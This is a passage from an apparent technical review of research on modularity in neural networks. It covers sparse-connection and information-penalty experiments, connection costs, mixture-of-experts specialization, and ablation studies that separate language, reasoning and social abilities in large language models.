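Wang clustered one graph repeatedly from different random starts, and the partitions agreed at 0.84 on average but at only 0.67 in the worst case. Partitions of two different graphs are unlikely to agree better than that, so a score of 0.6 between a weight-based and an activity-based partition would be close to the highest we could expect. The choice of algorithm can matter more. Fernando and Guitchounts tried four clustering settings, and in Llama the link between bridging coordinates and amplification appeared in 3%, 9%, 47% or 50% of the layers, depending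 on the setting.

**Resolution.** The two partitions of the eight-unit network disagree completely, but neither splits any of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. A finer partition into these four pairs would be compatible with both, yet its adjusted Rand index with either would be only 0.36. The same can happen in a language model. When Yu and colleagues divided a Qwen2.5 model into ten modules, they found one large module for programming. When they divided it into twenty, that module split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. A low score between those two partitions would reflect the difference in the number of groups rather than a conflict about what the units do.

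Li and colleagues tried 16 resolutions and kept the partition with the highest score. The resolution multiplies the chance term that *Q* subtracts, so raising it can only lower the best possible score. Their rule therefore favours the coarsest communities. Coarse communities can raise purity, the share of heads that belong to the main community for their role, and a single community containing every head would have a purity of 100%. That probably explains why a randomly initialized GPT-2 had a purity of 70% but an NMI of only 0.05.

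Attention heads in the same layer have no structural links to each other, but their activity is often strongly correlated because they all read the same residual stream. Communities based on activity therefore tend to group heads by layer, while communities based on weights have to span layers. The architecture thus creates some disagreement between the two even before training.

The chance term in *Q* comes from a null model of shuffled connections, but similarities don't behave like shuffled connections. If one unit resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first and third usually resemble each other too, so a similarity graph can have a high *Q* without any meaningful modules. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this null model may not suit their data, and they report the scores of untrained networks for comparison. Comparing a partition with random groups of units tests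 whether it is better than an arbitrary one. Testing whether training produced it requires a comparison with an untrained network. Fernando and Guitchounts' communities pass the first test, but they already matched the Jacobian before training.

How far the two clusterings agree can also depend on the stage of training. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks while discouraging two groups of units from sharing information. The groups became distinct in their activity earlier than in their weights, so an early comparison could find a real disagreement that disappears later in training.

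## Whether sparse connections or training pressure produce specialized modules

If activity and weights can settle into groups at different times, one grouping may cause the other. Researchers have tested this by imposing one kind of modularity on a network during training and then measuring another. Sparse connections between groups are the easiest kind to impose.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

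Béna and Goodman trained a recurrent network with two modules of 25 units each. Every unit is linked to all the units in its own module, but only a fraction *p* of the possible links between the modules exist. Each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network should output the first digit. Otherwise it should output the second, so a 0 and a 3 should give 3. The modules could divide this task neatly, because each needs only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other's digit is odd or even.

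With *n* units per module, there are 2*n*² links inside the modules and 2*pn*² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*). The share expected by chance is one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| *p* | Links in each direction | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 69 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

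- They trained a new classifier to name each digit from one module's activations.
- They trained a new classifier to name each digit from both modules' activations, then blanked out one module and measured the loss of accuracy.
- They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activations remained.

They rescaled each result so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is a perfect score, then subtracted a module's score for one digit from its score for the other. Suppose a classifier can name the first digit from module A's activations 91% of the time and the second digit 28% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the difference is 0.7. If module B has the opposite pattern, its difference is −0.7. The network's specialization is half the distance between these two differences, which is 0.7 here. It is zero if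 both modules carry both digits equally well.

The first and third measures test functional modularity. The second comes closer to testing causal separability, but it damages a classifier that the researchers added after training. The second measure therefore shows which module holds the information about a digit, not what the network's own answer depends on.

By all three measures, specialization was still weak at a *Q* above 0.4, and it rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reported similar results from an earlier version of the experiment, which used modules of 100 units. Two of the measures in that version began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49. The third, based on weight masks, rose from the start, but not substantially until *Q* was around 0.4.

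A network with a *Q* of 0.4 still has 69 links in each direction between its modules, nearly three for every unit, although that value sounds close to complete separation and the task needs only one bit. Specialization seems to depend on the ratio of how much information these links can carry to how much the other module could use, and *Q* doesn't measure this ratio. Accuracy also rose with *p*, so training would favor using any extra links.

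### What else affects specialization

Besides the wiring, the data affected how much the modules specialized. When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialized little, because each digit was a good predictor of the other. The modules specialized more when the pictures showed letters and each module had its own set of letters.

The modules also specialized much less when both saw both digits. In that case the main factor was module size, and the modules divided the work only when each was too small to recognize both digits. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two separate adders when they had room for them, which also suggests that spare capacity leads to duplication.

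Specialization also depended on the output arrangement. In one version, each module had its own output, and the more confident module gave the answer. Often one module made all the decisions, so it had to identify both digits. This scores as weak specialization on the three measures, although the modules still divide the labour, since one decides and the other supplies context. A shared output gave higher scores, as did a bottleneck of five units between the modules and the output.

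Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single pair of digits. When the pictures were constant and the modules had many links between them, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. When the pictures were noisy, so that each time step brought new information, specialization kept falling. In a third version, the digits appeared at random times. Both modules began to specialize in the first digit while it was the only one visible. Once both digits were visible, each module specialized in its own digit before the specialization faded again. Measuring only the last time step could therefore miss specialization that existed earlier.

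These results come from small networks with two modules that the researchers chose in advance. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they could have missed specialized structures spread across both modules. That is a realistic possibility, because tasks in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks separate along directions but not by unit.

### Making groups of units independent

Tomoda and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, leaving the wiring unconstrained and penalizing the information shared between two halves of a recurrent network. A second network estimates this mutual information from the halves' activations, and training adds the estimate to the main network's error. The estimator gets 20 training steps for every step of the main network so that its estimate keeps up with the main network's changes.

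In the memory task, the network had to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. In the signal task, the input was the sum of two chaotic signals, and the network had to recover both. In the table, activity *Q* is calculated from correlations between units, and weight *Q* from the recurrent weights. Both are calculated for the two halves chosen at the start.

| Task and training | Activity *Q* | Weight *Q* |
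|---|---|---|
| Memory, no information penalty | −0.016 | – |
| Memory, information penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Signals, no information penalty | – | −0.005 |
| Signals, information penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signals, information penalty but no L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 |

The penalty clearly divided the activity but changed the wiring only slightly. In the memory task, each half usually held one of the bits, although the penalty contains no term for the bits. Error on that task was about the same with the penalty (0.146) as without it (0.166), so the network could solve it about as well with mixed units as with divided ones.

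The last row of the table shows a mismatch between wiring and function in this direction too. Without an L2 penalty on the weights, the activity was just as divided, but the weights were hardly divided. The L2 penalty probably helps by shrinking links between the halves once those links are no longer useful.

In the memory task, activity *Q* rose within the first 300 training steps and weight *Q* rose more gradually, so Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialization probably drives the change in structure. This order is partly to be expected, because the penalty acts directly on activity and only indirectly on the weights. A penalty on wiring might well produce the opposite order. The result also comes only from the 10 of 20 runs that developed a clear structure.

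Some of the other runs show a weakness of the method. In one, a single half handled both bits while the other produced mostly noise. Noise shares no information with anything, so it satisfies the penalty without the two halves splitting the task.

The near-zero scores for ordinary training show only that two arbitrary halves of a network are not modules; the network may still contain modules divided along other lines. The experiment induced functional modularity and tested for structural modularity. It did not test causal separability, because the team measured activity and weights but not the effects of damage.

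### Changing goals and costly connections

Evolutionary biologists studied what produces modules long before these experiments, often using small simulated networks. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when the environment keeps changing between problems that combine the same sub-problems in different ways. A network with one part for each sub-problem can adapt by changing only how it combines those parts. In their simulations, networks evolved modules under changing goals but not under a fixed goal.

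Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, point out that this effect appears only when goals change at certain rates and can fail in other types of network. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) describes how modularity can evolve without constantly changing goals. One set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity under some conditions while preserving old patterns under others, and modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other. This is closer to the situation of a neural network that learns several tasks with one set of weights.

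Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler idea, that modules are a by-product of limiting connections. Their networks received eight pixels as input and had to indicate whether there was a target pattern on both the left and the right. Some populations evolved for accuracy alone. In others, selection also favoured shorter connections, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

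| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate units that solve the left and right sub-problems perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The networks with a connection cost also adapted faster. When the task changed from "left and right" to "left or right", they typically needed 3 generations to perform perfectly again, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse change, they needed 12, compared with 222.5. Combining connection costs with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

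Connection costs also raised *Q* on a task that could not be divided. The network had to report whether any four of eight pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. Networks with a connection cost were less modular on this task than on the divisible one. Connection costs therefore produce structural modules whether or not the task has separate functions for them to specialize in.

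A *Q* of 0.42 accompanied a left–right split in over half of the evolved networks, but very little specialization in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks. The number of links between modules probably explains much of the difference. The evolved networks had few connections overall, so the small share that crossed between modules amounted to very few links. Two densely connected modules can have dozens of links between them at the same *Q*.

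### Penalties on crossing weights

Clune and colleagues evolved their networks by random mutation. Gradient training can penalize unwanted connections directly, as Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did. They assign the units on either side of a weight matrix to clusters and measure

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

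With two clusters, a random division would score about 0.5. The best clustering found in an ordinary image classifier scored only 0.6. Networks were then trained with an added reward for a high *C*, using four arbitrarily chosen clusters of equal size.

Switching off one cluster at a time tests whether that cluster is necessary for a task, and switching off all the others tests whether it is sufficient. In these tests on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. However, clusters also specialized in classes in a network trained without the reward, so the reward had not added anything.

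Results for language models were no better. Clusters in a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions did not specialize in any category of question, with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse. In GPT-2, there was weak evidence that clustering reduced duplication. When any single cluster could predict the right answer on its own, usually only one or two could in the clustered model, whereas three or four often could in the ordinary model. However, the clusters specialized in individual examples rather than a recognizable task, and for about 80% of examples no single cluster was enough.

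Clustering made circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues pruned ordinary and clustered image classifiers separately for each class, removing connections that did not contribute to recognizing it. The circuits left in the ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered ones. Training for clustering penalized only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so the loss of those connections can't fully explain the difference.

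That small number may also explain why the clusters did not specialize. If the reward separates clusters in only one part of a network, earlier layers can still mix information before it reaches the clusters, and later layers can combine the clusters' outputs. The experiment induces structural modularity locally and tests for functional and causal modularity. Its negative result is convincing for these penalties, but it is weaker evidence about networks that are divided from input to output.

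In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Anna Soligo, Pietro Ferraro and David Boyle penalized connections throughout a network. They trained small networks to move around a grid using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In two tasks, the network had to reach a goal in two or three dimensions while avoiding moving obstacles. In another, it had to reach the correct one of two keys.

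Each unit has a position on a plane, and the penalty on a weight grows with the distance between the units it connects and with the logarithm of one plus the weight's size. At a distance factor of 1, the total penalty is 2 × log 2 = 1.39 for two weights of 1, but log 3 = 1.10 for a single weight of 2. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases, so the logarithmic penalty favors concentrating strength in a few connections more than L1 does. During training, units also swap places when this lowers the total penalty. The networks were most modular when training used both the distance penalty and the swaps.

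The result was one module for each axis of movement. To test what each module did, Soligo and colleagues effectively disabled it by replacing all its parameters with −50. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a strongly penalized network for the three-dimensional task, and up and down moves by 95% in one for the key task. In a less strongly penalized network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

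In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module made the network succeed less often but did not increase the share of moves that ended in failure. The remaining modules apparently still produced sensible moves. This is good evidence of causal separability as well as specialization, because it indicates that other functions survive the loss of a module.

However, the tasks favoured modularity because they were already almost separable by axis, with each axis having its own position inputs and movement outputs. Both modules in the key task needed to know which key was correct, and both kept using that signal however strong the penalty. The same method produced a single module when applied to the video game Pong, where the player moves along one axis.

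The modular networks also succeeded less often. At the penalty strength where modules first emerged, average success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. These networks had about 90% fewer parameters than ordinary ones, or 96.5% fewer in three dimensions, so some of the loss may come from their small size rather than their division into modules.

### One pool of experts per document

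Mixture-of-experts language models allow a cleaner test of training pressure, because the connections can stay the same while the training changes. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two models with the same design on the same data. Each had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which 8 routed experts process each token.

In the standard model, the router picks experts for every token separately. In EMO, all the tokens of a document have to use experts from one shared pool. The procedure for each document is:

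1. Draw the size of the pool at random, from 8 experts up to all 127 that the router can choose between. (The remaining expert is always active.)
2. Average the router's preferences over all the tokens in the document.
3. Put the experts with the highest averages in the pool.
4. For each token, let the router choose its 8 experts from the pool.

The method relies on the words in one document usually concerning the same subject, so experts that often share a pool can specialize in that subject together without anyone labeling the documents. Training normally also pushes the router to use all experts equally. This pressure would spread a document's tokens across too many experts if it applied to only a few documents at a time, so the team balanced the use of experts over a much larger set of documents.

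The experts in the two models specialized differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the standard model's groups mostly corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions or definite articles, while EMO's corresponded to subjects, such as health or US politics. Since the wiring was identical, the difference must come from the training constraint. This supports the view that separate wiring permits specialization without determining what the parts specialize in.

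Wang and colleagues then tested whether a few experts could work without the rest. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, they kept the experts that the router ranked highest on a small set of examples and deleted the others.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

Both full models score between 42% and 43% on MMLU, the better known of these collections, where guessing would give 25%. A loss of 15 points would remove most of the standard model's advantage over guessing. A more elaborate way of choosing the experts didn't restore its performance at small sizes, so poor selection doesn't fully explain the loss.

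The full EMO model performs about as well as the standard one. It scores slightly higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and lower on the other four sets of tests, including school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). The constraint seems to reduce performance slightly, by much less than the drop in success in the obstacle tasks.

EMO induces functional modularity. Deleting experts is a causal test, but only of whether the remaining experts are sufficient. The experts that are sufficient for biology might also be necessary for chemistry, just as addition depended on the weights in Csordás and colleagues' multiplication mask. The EMO team suggests that developers could switch off experts for unwanted subjects, such as gambling in an app for children. Testing this would require deleting one subject's experts and measuring how well the model still performs on the others.

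In a preliminary test of whether experts can be changed separately, they trained 32 experts further on their own and put them back among the other 96. The full model improved, but not to the level the 32 experts reached alone, so the unchanged experts still affected the result.

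## Ablation evidence for separate abilities in large language models

The experts in EMO specialize because its designers constrained its training. Most language models have no such constraint, so any separation between their abilities has to arise on its own. In August 2026, Han and colleagues concluded that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely distinct units in these models, much as they depend on distinct networks in the human brain.

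Of the 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 test physical reasoning and 9 test social reasoning. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, one pair is 132 − 129 and 130 − 129, and another is about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. A model's results on a task counted only if it solved both problems in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

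### Attribution patching

Even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million hidden units in its MLP layers, so ablating them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effects of ablating all of them at once. For example, the prompt "The keys on the table", which should lead to "are", might be paired with "The key on the table", which should lead to "is".

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every hidden unit's activation at the last token.
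2. Do the same for the alternative prompt.
3. Calculate each unit's gradient, which is how much a small rise in its activation would increase the model's preference for "are" over "is".
4. Give each unit a score: (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient.
5. Add up each unit's scores over all the pairs in the task, and keep the 0.1% of units with the highest totals.

If a unit's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.8. Changing the activation from 3 to 1 should therefore lower the preference for "are" by about 0.8. A unit scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts or has no influence on the verb.

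The method therefore finds units that distinguish one version of a problem from the other and misses units that both versions need equally. Because gradients describe small changes, it can also miss duplicate parts and dormant backups.

### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between the top units for every pair of tasks as intersection over union. They then ablated the top units for one task while running the model on a different task, giving those units the activations they would have had on the other version of the problem. In the table, overlaps are percentages and losses are percentage points of accuracy.

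| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

All six models showed the same pattern. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

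Language comes closest to a clean double dissociation, because removing other domains' units also lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. Social reasoning is the weakest case. Removing other domains' units lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as removing social units did, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

The last row of the table weights formal reasoning most heavily because about two thirds of the within-domain pairs come from it. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19 points instead of 26.

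### How much of an ability the top units carry

An overlap of 12.9% means two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top units. Random sets of this size would share 0.1%, so the sharing is far above chance, but most of a task's top units are not shared across its domain. The 46 sets together cover at most 4.6% of the hidden units, so they are far from a partition of the model.

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger and smaller sets. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains counted equally.

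| Units kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains remains statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't depend on the 0.1% cutoff. But the separation weakens as the sets grow. Han and colleagues explain that larger sets include units that are less specialized and overlap more by chance. Chance explains only part of the increase in overlap, because random sets of 5% would overlap by 2.6%, and the observed overlap is 10.2%. Removing most of an ability would also weaken others, since removing enough units to lower performance by 43 points within a domain also lowers it by nearly 17 points elsewhere.

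The size of the effect also depends on which activations are substituted. Swapping in values from the other version of a problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the top 0.1% of units in Qwen2.5-32B to zero or to their average, the losses within domains were much smaller, between 1.5 and 8.5 points, and the losses across domains were at most 1.3 points. The separation therefore appears with both methods, but either these units hold only a small part of each ability or other units compensate for their loss.

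In a larger ablation, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's units for one domain to zero, then asked the model how days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. Without its language units, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Without its physical reasoning units, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This evidence comes from a single question.

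These results concern functional modularity and causal separability. Han and colleagues did not measure whether units for the same domain have stronger connections to one another, so the evidence does not support their phrase "modular architecture" if it implies structural modularity. The units for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language units are also common in early ones.

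### Similar tasks and borrowed domains

Some tasks within a domain are close variants of one another. For instance, one arithmetic task uses digits and another uses number words. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template of two worked examples followed by the question. Overlap within a domain could therefore reflect similar prompts rather than a shared ability.

To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways. The best of these groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half that of the grouping by units. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. The effect was 0.14 with the measure designed to match human judgements of sentence meaning, and at least 0.38 with the other three. Similar wording therefore probably explains some of the overlap, but not all of it.

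They also ran the analysis on the small version of GPT-2. The model got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both. Its overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them. However, the standardized difference was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models, and it fell to 0.17 when they left out the language tasks.

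This is good evidence that the tasks alone do not produce the full pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern depends on a model being able to solve the tasks, because GPT-2 is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models, and attribution patching has little to measure when a model barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem. A medium-sized model that could solve only some of the reasoning tasks would be a better comparison.

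The four domains come from research on the human brain, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. Their algorithm also had to return exactly four groups, so the match doesn't show that four is the best number. Bhandari and colleagues found almost no match between a model's communities and psychologists' categories, but they studied whole weight matrices, which may be too coarse to show such a division.

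Han and colleagues compare the resemblance between models and brains to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. They argue that modularity cannot depend on the need to save energy, since a model is not penalized for using more units. That seems right, but the resemblance is weaker evidence for a general principle of intelligence, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may inherit some of their divisions from human thought.

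### Language units and language circuits

In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) took both their domains and their method from neuroscience. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, a contrast that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They treated each coordinate of the residual stream after each block as a unit, and selected the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences.

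Setting these units to zero severely reduced performance on language tests in all ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", one Mistral model produced little but the word "fool", repeated. It could still finish the sentence when the same number of randomly chosen units were set to zero instead.

Results beyond language were mixed. For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that responded more to hard than to easy arithmetic. For social reasoning, they compared responses to stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Only three of the ten models showed specialization for reasoning, and four for social reasoning.

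Even the language result is not evidence of causal separability. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it fails at every task presented in words. Han and colleagues' language units are much more selective, probably because the model needs them to choose between forms such as "stand" and "stands", not to read the question.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues' units may not be a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation tends to pick these units, and setting them to zero damages a model in general. Random units are a poor control because few of them have such large activations. The selected units did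 respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but this selectivity alone doesn't explain the damage.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit here is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can perform a task when every other connection carries activations from a different input. They measured its success by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

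If the full model scores 10, the fully corrupted model −2 and the circuit 8.2, the circuit's faithfulness is 10.2/12, or 85%. Circuits had to be at least this faithful, and the average circuit for a task needed between about 0.7% and 3% of the connections.

They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five formal tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement or the plurals of invented words. The other tasks were functional, such as recalling capital cities or tracking which box holds an apple. The team compared the circuits' connections and also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives medians.

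| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps give little support for a single language module, because formal tasks share hardly more connections with each other than with functional tasks. Faithfulness separates formal from functional tasks more clearly. The two measures can differ because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends mostly on the important ones. Even so, the formal tasks are far from interchangeable, since one formal task's circuit typically recovers only 11% of the performance on another.

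Han and colleagues found a much sharper boundary around language than Hanna and colleagues did, probably partly because their methods differed. Han and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring units, whereas Hanna and colleagues kept everything needed to reach 85% faithfulness, including general-purpose parts. Every resulting circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran between MLPs. Han and colleagues' results also become less modular as they include more units.

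The choice of language tasks also matters. Three of the eight tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement between a word like "this" or "these" and the noun after it. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues searched for the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement share units. A set of tasks with many kinds of agreement will therefore make language look more unified than a set that also covers word meanings and invented plurals.

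### Overlap in an untrained network

Han and colleagues studied only trained models, so the overlaps they found don't show how much of the pattern comes from training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) applied attribution patching to a 410-million-parameter model before training and then at every early training step. They used 14 tasks: eight in language, four in physical reasoning and two in social reasoning. For each task, they kept the top 1% of units (983).

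Before any training, two tasks that tested agreement between a determiner ("this", "these", "that" or "those") and a noun already shared 15.3% of their top units. One task used regular plurals such as "boys" and the other used irregular ones such as "axes". The overlap was about 15 times what random sets would share. It was also 3.6 times the baseline of 4.2%, which was the average overlap after one training step between each of these tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun.

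An untrained network has no grammar, so this overlap can't reflect a learned ability. It may instead come from the wording of the prompts. In both tasks the prompt ends with the determiner, so the same change of word, such as "that" to "those", alters the same units even when the weights are random. In the third version the prompt ends with an adjective that is the same in both members of a pair. The first MLP layer in this type of model takes only the current token as input, so its activations would be the same for both.

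This explanation fits the finding that about 40% of the top units for the first two tasks were in the first layer, compared with none for the third. However, some top units remained in the first layer when a random word replaced the adjective, and Li and Li leave the cause open.

Overlap in a trained model is therefore not evidence of learned sharing unless it is compared with overlap in an untrained copy, as Fernando and Guitchounts recommend. GPT-2 can't serve as the untrained copy for the six large models, because it is trained and has a different design. Researchers also need to check whether the form of the answers affects which units rank highest, since changing the answer words in Li and Li's artificial examples replaced about 85% of the top units.

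Their evidence is narrow, though. The large early overlap involves one pair of tasks about a single grammatical construction, in one size of model. Li and Li followed only the earliest steps of two training runs, which also differed in numerical precision. Training still raised the overlap from 15% to more than 50% within about 80 steps.

The early overlap also can't explain Han and colleagues' results for physical reasoning, because in Li and Li's model, which had not learned the physical tasks, these tasks generally overlapped about as much with other domains as with one another. The overlap alone can't explain the ablation results either, because a model must have abilities before ablation can selectively reduce its accuracy, and an untrained model lacks them.

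Han and colleagues suggest that models develop separate units to keep different computations from interfering with one another. Li and Li reply that the division exists before learning, so this can't be its origin. That conclusion is too strong, because their untrained model shows only that one pair of similar tasks shares units, not that four abilities separate. Avoiding interference could also still explain what training adds.

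### Keystone neurons

Other experiments have found units that nearly every ability depends on. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a problem in another language. They looked for units with high activations on all four, then removed more and more of the highest-ranked ones until the model failed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons, counting single channels in both the attention layers and the MLPs as neurons.

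In Llama-3.1-8B, the set of keystone neurons contained 30 of about 1.2 million neurons. The version trained to follow instructions had 90, and setting these to zero reduced its scores on all four benchmarks to zero. Removing 90 random neurons only lowered its general knowledge score from 71.3% to 70.6%. Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their averages also reduced every score to zero, so the damage isn't specific to zero ablation. The neurons identified using different sets of prompts overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model.

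Guessing on the multiple-choice test of general knowledge would give about 25%, so a model that scores zero is probably failing to produce a usable answer and may still have some of its knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons also reduced every score to zero, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model could still predict text fairly well. In the Llama model, perplexity rose from 12 to 522, which is much closer to a general collapse.

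Keystone neurons are an exception to causal separability, because removing them damages more than one ability. Attribution patching would probably miss many of them. Ji and colleagues found that their activations are high and relatively steady across prompts, so the activations may differ little between two versions of the same problem, which would give these neurons low scores. Han and colleagues' sets could then be largely separate even if every task relied on the same keystone neurons.

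The two findings are compatible because a model could have separate units for grammar and arithmetic that all depend on a small shared set. Combining the methods would show how much the domains share. Researchers could check how many keystone neurons appear in each domain's top units, then measure whether partly weakening the keystone neurons harms some domains more than others.
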